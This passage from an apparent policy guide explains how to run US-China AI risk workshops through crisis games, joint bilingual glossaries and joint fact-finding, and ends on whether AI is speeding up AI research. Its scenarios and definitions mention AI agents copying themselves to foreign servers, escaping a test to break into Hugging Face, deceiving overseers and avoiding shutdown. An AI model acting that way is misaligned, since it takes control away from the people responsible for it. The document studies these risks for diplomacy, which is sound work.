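If Team A warns Team B in the first move, the control team changes one inject in the second move so that the security service is unsure whether the intrusion was deliberate. Players then see that the early warning helped them. If Team A stays silent, a foreign newspaper names the company before the second discussion starts. Two people from each team meet face to face in the last ten minutes of the third move.

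The first and third moves also test existing proposals. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends that the two governments set up procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Team A may find notification much less attractive when its own company cannot say what the agent has done, even though most people can agree to such procedures in principle.

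Running a game takes most of a day, so organisers have to extend the two-and-a-half-day timetable. A game meant to expose problems should come after the sides have explained their fears and before they look for solutions. If the group already favours an option, organisers can build the game around that option and run it later.

### Separating a choice from the scenario

Debriefs often suffer because play runs late. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Mandell Clip 6* shows a three-hour class at the Harvard Kennedy School in which 60 students spend almost two hours negotiating a Pacific Rim trade deal in country roles. The lecturer, Brian Mandell, then starts the debrief with data from the simulation. This is a good idea because people who have just played remember their own reasons much better than anyone else's.

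After the twelve-player game, the facilitator spends ten minutes getting players out of their roles, partly by asking them to change seats. Each team then takes part in a 20-minute session of reading out the information it had at every move. This is usually the most surprising part. For example, Team B may learn that another team's silence, which it took as a sign of guilt, was due to an internal argument about whether the company's logs were reliable.

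The next 40 minutes go to questions that distinguish what players chose from what the writers made almost inevitable:

- "Which option did you nearly choose, and what stopped you?"
- "If one fact on your sheet had been different, which one would have changed your decision?"
- "What did you want to do that the game didn't allow?"
- "What did you assume about the other team that nobody had told you?"
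- "Would the officials you know have done the same, and if not, why not?"

Suppose Team B shut down servers in Country A during the second move. If its members say they would have done so even if nobody had died, the group learns something about how they think, but if they say the death left them no alternative, the decision is mostly a result of how the scenario was written. Players' guesses about what they would have done otherwise aren't very reliable, so a better check is to run the game again with different people and leave the death out.

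The facilitator can also use the decision forms here. If Team A put the chance of a deliberate attack at 5% and Team B put it at 70%, the facilitator can ask Team B what evidence would have lowered its estimate, and ask Team A whether it would have handed that evidence over. The Two Moonshots players' recommendations followed closely from the dangers they emphasised, so facilitators should use the forms players filled in before the game to check whether playing changed anybody's mind or only gave them a new example of what they already believed.

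The last 20 minutes are for deciding what to carry into the rest of the workshop. If the sides argued over whether logs can prove an accident, they should investigate that question together. They should also add any fears that came out during play to the list they have already made.

### Performance and intelligence gathering

Players know that their rivals are watching, and they may use the game to look tough, or more peaceful than their government is. At a nuclear meeting in Hawaii in June 2012, eight Chinese and 25 American participants tried to discuss how a crisis might escalate. Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs (2013), in *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VII Report*, complain that the Chinese participants kept returning to their promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a "cure-all", which blocked concrete discussion. The meeting used panels and small groups rather than a game, but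 the same thing would happen in a game if a well-known policy already covered the main decision. An AI accident is a better subject partly because neither government has a standard answer for it.

It also helps to give people modest roles. A player who runs a hospital network has to decide whether to turn off the computers, with no official doctrine to follow. Players can still be bolder than they would be in a real crisis, since nobody dies in the game. The facilitator should ask about this in the debrief.

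A more serious objection is that these meetings can be used to gather intelligence. The Pentagon agency that paid for the 2012 meeting wanted to learn more about Chinese nuclear strategy as well as reduce misunderstandings, and the organisers prepared a more detailed report for US government personnel and others with clearance. The former official who described the Green-Land game assumes that someone at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans. The official is content with this because it gets the American message to Beijing faster.

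That attitude is sensible for messages that a side wants to send, but it doesn't protect a player who, under pressure, reveals how long a ministry really takes to reach its minister, or what would make a government retaliate. Civilian incidents in invented countries carry less of this risk than military ones, and writers should leave out any decision that a player would need to draw on secret plans to make well. The co-chairs should also agree beforehand who may take notes, what happens to the decision forms, and whether either side will write a longer report for its government, which the other side should know about.

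These precautions make the game less realistic. That is usually acceptable for scientists discussing AI, because they mostly want to find missing procedures and mistaken assumptions, and they can do that without rehearsing a war.

### Games mistaken for forecasts

A vivid game can make people too confident that real events would end the same way. Someone who spends a morning watching Team B retaliate may go home convinced that a real government would do so, and a minister who hears the story third-hand will not know that the scenario's writers chose to have a patient die. The danger is greater between rivals, because "the Chinese side shut down our servers" can sound like an intelligence report even if three of the six players were American.

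Green's figures, which sometimes make people enthusiastic about role-play, come from many groups playing conflicts whose outcomes the researcher already knew. There is no comparable record for a single group playing an invented crisis. The organisers can make this clear by running the same scenario at least twice and reporting where the groups differed. If they can run it only once, their report should describe the decisions players found difficult and the information they lacked, and leave out who came out ahead.

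Both co-chairs should approve a single page for participants to take home. It should state which facts the scenario writers invented and which choices the players made, and refer to the teams only as A and B. A government can check a sentence such as "Team A waited nine hours because nobody knew who was allowed to send a warning" against its own procedures.

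## Writing a joint bilingual glossary

The players in that game could easily agree that a country should warn others when it loses control of an AI system. Months later they might find that the Americans meant only a system nobody can stop, while the Chinese also meant a terrorist getting weapons advice from a chatbot. An interpreter would probably not have caught this, because *shikong* is the correct Chinese translation of "loss of control" and nobody would have had a reason to ask what each side meant by it.

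Unlike an interpreter, a glossary team has months to ask each delegation what it would count as an example of a term. The team can find out where one word covers two concepts and where the two sides define the same concept differently.

### One word for safety and security

The best-known problem in US-China talks on AI is the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". *AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes safety risks, which come from an AI system's own flaws and limits, from security risks, which come from people who deliberately attack it. Chinese speakers know the difference between an accident and an attack, but a listener can't tell from *anquan* alone which one they mean.

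Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" from context, and they don't always choose the same word. The official English title of China's main framework on AI risks is "AI Safety Governance Framework", but China Daily writes about "AI security risks" when describing it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the two names would be identical in a literal Chinese translation. The choice of word can matter politically. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, argues that in Washington "safety" now suggests a shared vulnerability and "security" a competitive advantage.

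Nuclear experts have had the same trouble. American and Chinese scientists published a nuclear security glossary in 2008 whose Chinese title used *he anquan* for "nuclear security". In the glossary that the five main nuclear powers published in 2022, *he anquan* means nuclear safety and *he anbao* means nuclear security. Someone who learned the term from the 2008 title could misread a chapter heading in the 2022 glossary.

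AI researchers could borrow *anbao*, but it tends to suggest guards and fences, so it is an odd word for protecting a model's training data. Until they settle on a term, the chair can ask speakers whether they mean accidents, attacks or both.

### The nuclear glossaries

The 2008 glossary came from two groups that had been meeting for almost 20 years, one from the US National Academy of Sciences and one from the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament. According to the preface of the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, they had often noticed that they understood a term differently even when the interpreter had translated it properly. They took up the idea of a glossary in April 2006. The Chinese group drew up a first list of terms, and the two groups met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007. Outside experts in both countries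 then reviewed the text, and the groups settled it in November 2007.

The groups sorted the terms into three classes. Most needed only a matching term in the other language. Some had one meaning in one language and several possible equivalents in the other, so the groups wrote a common definition. The rest had several meanings even within one language, so the glossary gives the interpretations a reader might meet, for example among soldiers or diplomats. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) mentions "deterrence" and "active defense" among the terms that need precise definitions.

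Governments then wrote joint glossaries too. In nuclear diplomacy, the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain call themselves the P5. A group led by China wrote their first glossary (P5, 2015), meeting in Beijing once a year from 2012 to 2014. The second (P5, 2022) added a chapter on verification. According to its foreword, the definitions have no legal status and commit nobody to a position. In cyber security, Russian and American experts published joint terminology through the EastWest Institute, a think tank, in 2011 and 2014.

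| Glossary | Size | How the authors handled definitions |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese scientists, nuclear security, 2008 | About 1,000 terms | Paired most terms, and defined the difficult ones together or listed several meanings |
| P5, nuclear terms, 2015 | 227 terms | Agreed on definitions by consensus |
| P5, nuclear terms, 2022 | 60 new terms | Agreed on definitions by consensus |
| Brookings and Tsinghua, AI, 2024–2026 | 36 main terms on the American list | Each side wrote its own |

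The National Academies credit the 2008 glossary with leading to the P5's, but an official interviewed by the European Leadership Network traced the idea to US-Soviet treaty negotiations. Both accounts may be true. The P5 formally agreed to write a glossary in 2009, soon after the scientists had published theirs, and China had by then taken part in a similar project. The P5 submitted their glossaries to conferences reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this doesn't show that any negotiator has used them.

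### Two lists of AI terms

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) instead produced two parallel lists, with each side writing its own definitions, although Colin Kahl of the American team told China Daily that the result was a shared glossary. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, members of that team explained that both sides wanted to know precisely what the other meant.

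Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American list, began with 26 main terms in August 2024 and added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The American authors took definitions from government publications where they could, but they don't present any as official. The Chinese companion, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered entries under the same five headings. Its 14 authors include two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology.

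Many of the paired entries hardly differ. For example, both sides define an unmanned underwater vehicle as a vehicle that works underwater with nobody inside. The interesting entries are on control and disclosure.

| Term | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it | Divides such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and lists five features of the unacceptable kind |
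| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training | Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike |
| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to the people who deal with it | People can understand, explain and trust what the system does, but transparency must not harm national interests |

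On the Chinese list, an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes during the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances, and it learns in ways people can't predict. A drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can recall is an autonomous weapon on the American list, but it isn't "unacceptable" on the Chinese list, because someone can stop it. An American who heard a Chinese colleague support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons might therefore expect a much wider ban than the colleague had in mind. Some weapons also fit neither Chinese category. A weapon that nobody can recall but that never learns lacks one of the five features, yet it isn't "acceptable" either, because people must be able to intervene in an acceptable weapon at any time.

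The American and Chinese entries on meaningful human control could lead two inspectors to opposite verdicts. Suppose a well-trained officer with good information launches a weapon that chooses among several targets an hour later. This might satisfy the American entry but not the Chinese one, because no human confirms the final target. An officer who clicks "confirm" at every step, with ten seconds to look at a blurred picture, might satisfy the Chinese entry but not the American one. The Chinese authors add that scholars invented the phrase and that it isn't an official military term. The Americans also took their wording from scholars, at a Washington think tank.

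Some terms have no counterpart in the other language. For "chain of command", the Chinese authors offer "command relationship" as the most similar Chinese idea. This is useful to know before asking a Chinese officer who would be in the chain of command.

### Taking "loss of control" through the procedure

A group that wants to write its own glossary should start with real misunderstandings. During ordinary sessions, a note-taker can record every exchange in which the answer didn't fit the question. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), Brookings and Tsinghua proposed 20 AI risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them. "Loss of control" followed in January 2026. In a workshop, that term might get onto the list because an American asked how Chinese laboratories would handle a loss of control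 and got an answer about keeping chemical weapons recipes out of training data.

**Drafting.** Each side then writes its definition in its own language without seeing the other's. Otherwise the side that finishes first, or writes better English, frames the discussion. Each draft should cite its sources and give one example of something the term covers and one of something it doesn't.

The American entry on loss of control describes a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, and built one from the ordinary meaning of control and the government's AI safety framework. In Li's definition,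 loss of control occurs when a system doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The entry also lists a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could use.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company could have overall control of an agent it built and runs, but not effective control of a particular break-in by that agent.

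The sides exchange drafts and have them translated. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, should then translate each draft back to catch errors like the one in Li's bilingual entry. Li warns in the Chinese text that terrorists could learn to make weapons if nobody manages the relevant knowledge effectively, but the English version has "without insufficient management", which means the reverse. Most readers will guess what went wrong here, but they might not notice the same slip in a definition they had never seen.

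The group classifies two definitions as the same, overlapping or different by applying both to a few cases. Participants should write down their answers before anyone speaks. The answers below are one reading of the two published entries.

| Case | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to foreign servers, and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
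| A hospital's booking agent ignores its instructions, but staff can switch it off | Probably not | Loss of control |
| A terrorist gets weapons advice from a model that does exactly what its user asks | Not on these facts | Loss of control over weapons knowledge |
| OpenAI's models leave a test and break into Hugging Face, as in July 2026 | Depends on whether staff could still direct or oversee them | Loss of control |

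The definitions overlap, and the Chinese one is wider. The group could have treated them as the same if both sides had given the same answer in every case, and would have needed two separate terms if they had agreed on none.

**Agreeing or printing both.** The group could try a narrower joint definition, such as "nobody responsible for an AI system can direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm". Under that definition, the booking agent case would count as a malfunction and the terrorist's request as misuse, for which Li's text already uses the word *lanyong*. The glossary would still cover all the Chinese participants' concerns, but under three separate terms.

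They may still refuse. Li took the category of weapons knowledge from a government framework, and a scholar can't drop part of that framework just because an American objects. If they do refuse, the group should print both definitions with the table of cases underneath. Anyone who later drafts a promise to report "any loss of control" within 24 hours can then see that the two governments might be promising different things. Researchers who want to count such incidents together will need the table too.

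Half an hour per term is reasonable, so a 90-minute session can cover three terms. The group should also set a date for reviewing the entries. The nuclear glossary was due for review a year after publication, which seems slow for AI.

### An easy product?

Critics suspect that governments write glossaries because it is easier than settling disagreements. The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) collects their complaints about the P5's glossary. The glossary's first edition borrowed many definitions from older glossaries and left out disarmament terms, which disappointed countries without nuclear weapons. One earlier report had warned that people would see the glossary as "lightweight", or as a distraction from "real" disarmament.

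The second edition didn't fully resolve this. Only three of its 60 terms come under strategic policy, where one would expect the serious disagreements, yet it includes "detonator". The Brookings and Tsinghua lists also contain many terms for drones and boats that were unlikely to be misunderstood.

Officials from the P5 told the European Leadership Network that this was the "nuts and bolts technical work" that disarmament needs, and that adopting an older definition reaffirms that definition. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior State Department official for arms control, also thought the work necessary, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). This is a fair defence of defining terms that a treaty will use, but a weaker defence of a long list, because a working group that has to show progress can always add more terms, such as the names of missile components.

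The criticism is much less convincing for an entry such as "autonomous weapon". Writing it showed that the two sides would be arguing about different sets of weapons, even though it didn't settle what armies may build. Diplomats who skip this work may discover such a difference only after they have signed an agreement. Organisers can test each proposed term by asking who has misunderstood it and when. If nobody can remember an example, they should leave the term out. They should be especially suspicious if the terms that caused trouble in the meetings are missing from the list, since people can use any technical task to put off a political argument.

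### Definitions that contain a policy

Another objection is that whoever defines a problem has already partly decided what to do about it. Dong Ting, who co-wrote the Chinese list, makes this argument in an article on the Tsinghua CISS website, describing a new form of power in which someone turns their own definition of risk into "the unquestioned 'scientific consensus'". In the version the Inquirer reprinted, Dong gives an American example: talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems, and so, presumably, away from other dangers.

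Both lists include policy positions among their definitions. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons quotes a government working paper arguing that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. The entry on transparency makes an exception for national interests, which would let a government refuse almost any request for information and still call itself transparent.

The American definition of "catastrophic risk" looks more neutral because it has numbers. It requires permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population (about 68 million people in the United States), or the sudden loss of at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment. These thresholds come from a book about US defence planning in the 1960s. An AI-designed virus that killed ten million Americans but left infrastructure intact would not meet this definition. A treaty that covered only catastrophic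 risks in this sense would give governments few duties.

Printing both definitions is a good safeguard because readers can see whose definition they are using. A single agreed definition needs more care. Its drafters can check whether an opponent of each side's policy could use it to state their case. For example, someone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons can use the American definition to explain what they want to ban, but would first have to dispute the Chinese one. Recommendations can go in a separate note. Li's entry on loss of control does this fairly well by putting the definition and the measures under separate headings.

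The choice of terms will still be political. The Chinese side may want to include "technology blockade", and the Americans may want "theft of model weights". The simplest solution is to let each side add an equal number of terms that the other can't veto.

### Signs that people use it

Publication is not strong evidence that a glossary is being used, and neither is a favorable mention elsewhere. The China Focus essay praises the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary for its precise definition of "frontier model", a term that isn't on the American list. The essay is more persuasive when it complains that there is no process for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency.

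Better signs would include:

- participants ask "In your sense or ours?" when a listed term comes up;
- interpreters have the list in the booth and follow it;
- someone corrects an entry because it caused confusion at a later meeting;
- people who didn't write the glossary use its definitions accurately;
- officials copy an entry, or its warning about two meanings, into a draft of their own.

Members of both delegations have published papers since the dialogue began, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. A reader could check whether the American and Chinese papers use the listed terms as their own side defined them. This would be a modest test, since the delegates are the people most likely to remember the definitions.

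The official dialogue that the two presidents announced in May 2026 would be harder. Ryan Hass, in the Brookings podcast, calls the Biden administration's only attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If the next agenda has an item on *anquan*, an official who has read a glossary should at least ask whether it means accidents, attacks or both, though a glossary can't make two governments want to discuss the same things.

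## Investigating a disputed AI risk question together

Two delegations can agree on what a term means and still disagree about the facts. American and Chinese scientists might agree on a definition of "loss of control" but disagree about whether a company's logs can prove that a particular loss of control was an accident. If each side asks its own experts, the group will probably end up with two reports and still disagree. In joint fact-finding, both sides instead agree on the question, methods and experts before anyone knows the results.

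### How joint fact-finding works

Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar and mediator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method with colleagues for public disputes, many of them environmental. MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Multi-Party Dispute Resolution* describes a typical dispute in which a utility wants to build a gas-fired power plant and environmentalists and neighbours object to the pollution. Normally each side hires experts to attack the other side's experts, and the public concludes that anyone can buy a scientist. In *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (2007), Herman Karl, Susskind and Katherine Wallace proposed that the parties instead work with the experts throughout, from planning the study to explaining its results.

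Applied to the power plant, the procedure might look like this.

1. **Frame the question.** No study can answer "Is the plant safe?", because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept. A study can estimate how much the plant would raise nitrogen dioxide at the local school.
2. **Choose the experts.** Each side proposes names and may reject the other's. The experts disclose who has paid them before.
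3. **Agree on data and methods.** The parties settle which weather records to use, which computer model, and how to report uncertainty.
4. **Agree on what each result would mean.** Below one level, the neighbours drop this objection. Above another, the utility pays for filters. In between, they measure the air for a year.
5. **Do the work.** Both sides see interim results at the same time, so neither can prepare its attack early.
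6. **Report the results.** The experts state what they agree on, what they still dispute and what nobody knows.

Parties are most tempted to skip the fourth step, because it requires them to imagine losing. If they skip it, whoever dislikes the result can find fault with the method afterwards.

The method is slow, and a party that benefits from the present situation can use it to delay a decision. It also fails if the dispute isn't really about the facts, for example if the neighbours would oppose even a perfectly clean plant. A facilitator can check by asking each side privately what it would do if the study went against it. If neither would act differently, the study isn't worth the money.

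### Opponents who design the test themselves

In an adversarial collaboration, experts who disagree design a test together, often with a colleague as referee, and publish the result jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term, but one of the best examples is older. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting different results when they studied whether people perform better if they help set their own goals. Erez found that they did, while Latham found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. They asked Edwin Locke, who knew them both, to referee a series of joint experiments, which they published in 1988.

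Much of the difference came from how they had assigned the goals. Latham had explained to people why they were getting a goal, while Erez had only told them what it was. Neither had realized from reading the other's papers that "assigned goal" meant two different treatments.

Kahneman's own collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, which Barbara Mellers refereed, ended less conclusively in 2001. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on experiments about a common error in judging probabilities, but still disagreed about what some of the results meant.

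An adversarial collaboration suits a workshop whose participants include the leading researchers on both sides of a technical argument. If the participants are mostly former officials, or if the researchers' employers have money at stake, outside experts are a better choice. In US-China talks, the technical disagreement may not follow nationality. A Chinese and an American sceptic may share a view that colleagues from both countries reject. They should then form one team, which also usefully breaks up the delegations.

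### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The most impressive case of rivals investigating a disputed question together began in 1986. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. One American objection was that Moscow could cheat on a ban by setting off small explosions underground. Experts from East and West had met to discuss the same problem as early as 1958. How small an explosion seismometers could detect depended partly on the ground around the Soviet test site, where American scientists had no instruments.

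In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran led the project for the Americans, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, supported it in Moscow. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, the first of three stations within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site.

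They measured the background noise in the ground and how well seismic waves travelled through it. The ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so instruments there could detect smaller explosions than in many other places. In September 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty limit on underground nuclear tests at the time was equivalent to 150,000 tons.

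This was good evidence about the instruments, but it did not settle whether a government could hide a test. The seismologists knew when and where the chemical explosions would happen, and a government trying to cheat might muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their equipment during the tests.

American supporters of a test ban used the findings in Congress. In 1988 the two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they signed new verification rules for the treaty that set the limit. The scientists had shown that the Soviet government would accept American instruments near a secret site. But Mikhail Gorbachev was becoming more willing to accept inspections anyway, and nobody can say how much difference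 the project made.

Much of the project's success came from its choice of what to measure. Measurements of seismic background noise in Kazakhstan revealed nothing about the design of a Soviet warhead, but both sides needed them. A group working on AI should look for quantities that both sides need to know and can measure without revealing secrets.

### A joint assessment of Iran's missiles

The EastWest Institute, the think tank that also sponsored the Russian-American cyber terminology, ran a project closer to an intelligence assessment. The United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, and said they would defend against Iran. Russia suspected the real target was its own missiles. The institute brought together technical experts from both countries, who published *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential* in May 2009.

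They estimated that Iran could build a simple nuclear device within one to three years of deciding to do so. A missile able to carry a one-ton nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometres would take perhaps six to eight years. They reasoned from the engineering, noting for instance that Iran's liquid-fuelled missiles were based on old Scud technology, which is hard to adapt for longer ranges. They also concluded that the planned defences would not reliably protect Europe against Iranian missiles if Iran ever had them.

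The experts framed the question well by asking how far a rocket will carry a given load, which an engineer from either country can calculate. Asking whether the missile shield was aimed at Russia would have produced accusations from both sides. The conclusion about the shield was more contentious, since it depended on what a defence has to achieve to be worth building.

In September 2009 President Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech sites in favour of a different system. His administration cited its own intelligence that Iran's long-range missiles were developing more slowly than expected and its shorter-range ones faster. It also wanted better relations with Moscow. The joint report may have made the decision easier to defend, but there is little public evidence that it did more. Iran also test-fired a solid-fuel missile the day after the report came out, which is a good reason to set a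 review date when a group publishes estimates about a changing technology.

### Forecasters who stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute applied adversarial collaboration to AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people into two groups. The concerned group were experts who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing with one another.

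| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The estimates moved slightly towards each other, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

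The institute concluded that the groups disagreed mostly about how the world works over the long run, including how quickly societies change and how readily people would respond to a danger. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

The participants gave these numbers before AI agents could do a day's skilled work, and later evidence suggests that both camps underestimated how quickly AI would progress in the near term. In a larger tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since set up a panel of experts who regularly answer new questions about AI, so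 it can compare their forecasts with what happens.

The study is a reason for workshop organisers to avoid a question like "Will AI destroy us?" It took eight weeks, far longer than any US-China dialogue can spare, and its participants did not have governments watching them. A narrower question that can be answered by next year would be more likely to work.

### Joint assessments without joint research

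The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a much wider scope. It began as an interim report in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute, and an advisory panel includes people nominated by some thirty governments, including China's. The report summarises published research, explains where experts disagree and avoids recommending policies.

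This resembles the last step of joint fact-finding without most of the earlier steps. Governments nominate advisers, but they don't agree on a test or on what a result would oblige them to do. The report also depends on what companies publish, so a company can leave a gap in it by withholding information. The report is still a useful starting point for a workshop, because participants can choose one of its open questions to investigate.

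Brookings and Tsinghua have worked on a narrower subject, AI risks from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit them with progress towards a common understanding of these risks. The subject is a sensible choice because neither government has to defend these actors. But the two sides could agree on which misuses are possible and still not know how likely a particular model is to help with them.

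The two teams could test a claim from the same article. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Chinese scientists may suspect that the testers used English prompts or chose unusually cautious American models. A joint team could agree on the same requests in English and Chinese, the same settings and the same definition of a refusal. Two graders, one from each country, would mark every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The team would publish the refusal rates but keep the requests and answers private, since terrorists could use the requests that succeeded.

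### Does AI speed up AI research?

The harder question of how far AI will automate AI research became urgent in autumn 2026. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, governments will have less time to notice a dangerous model and respond. *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop held by the Washington research centre CSET, describes two camps. One sees the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and very rapid progress, and the other sees it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

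In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". A few weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that the pace at which Anthropic's models get better at well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025.

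The two reports are about different companies, so both could be right. People at a workshop should notice this first, because they could easily start defending one report against the other.

"Speeding up research" can mean at least three things: staff produce more output, each researcher gets more done, or the company's models improve faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the first meaning when it reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though colleagues at METR disagree.

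Even productivity can mean either speed or value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher may use AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two days. That is a large gain in speed, but a small gain in value if nobody would otherwise have made the chart.

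Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to connect a researcher's speed to a company's progress. In the model, progress is the product of better methods and more computing power for training. Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Suppose better methods normally account for half of a company's progress and growth in computing power accounts for the other half, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. If methods improve *m* times as fast as before, overall progress is ½*m* + ½ times as fast. Suppose also that researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so that *m* is the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work. If their work speeds up ninefold, methods improve three times as fast (√9) and overall progress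 is twice as fast (½ × 3 + ½).

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in better methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, a company whose researchers got through 50% more work would progress only about 11% faster, and could honestly call that insignificant. The last row uses a figure from Anthropic's staff, who put their average speed-up at about twelve times in informal polls, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The match with METR's estimate is suggestive, but the model leaves out that good ideas get harder to find, and METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial with older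 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

So part of the apparent disagreement would disappear if both companies reported the same quantity. The natural choice is the one in the last column, because it determines how much warning governments get.

**Data.** Other disagreements would remain even then. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely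 to the benchmarks.

The conclusion can also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. An outside scientist using only the public scores could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who works at Anthropic, even if both are equally careful.

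Google's internal index, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet by late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have meant something narrower than end-to-end acceleration, or the situation may have changed since October. A joint team would need to ask which explanation is right, using the October definitions.

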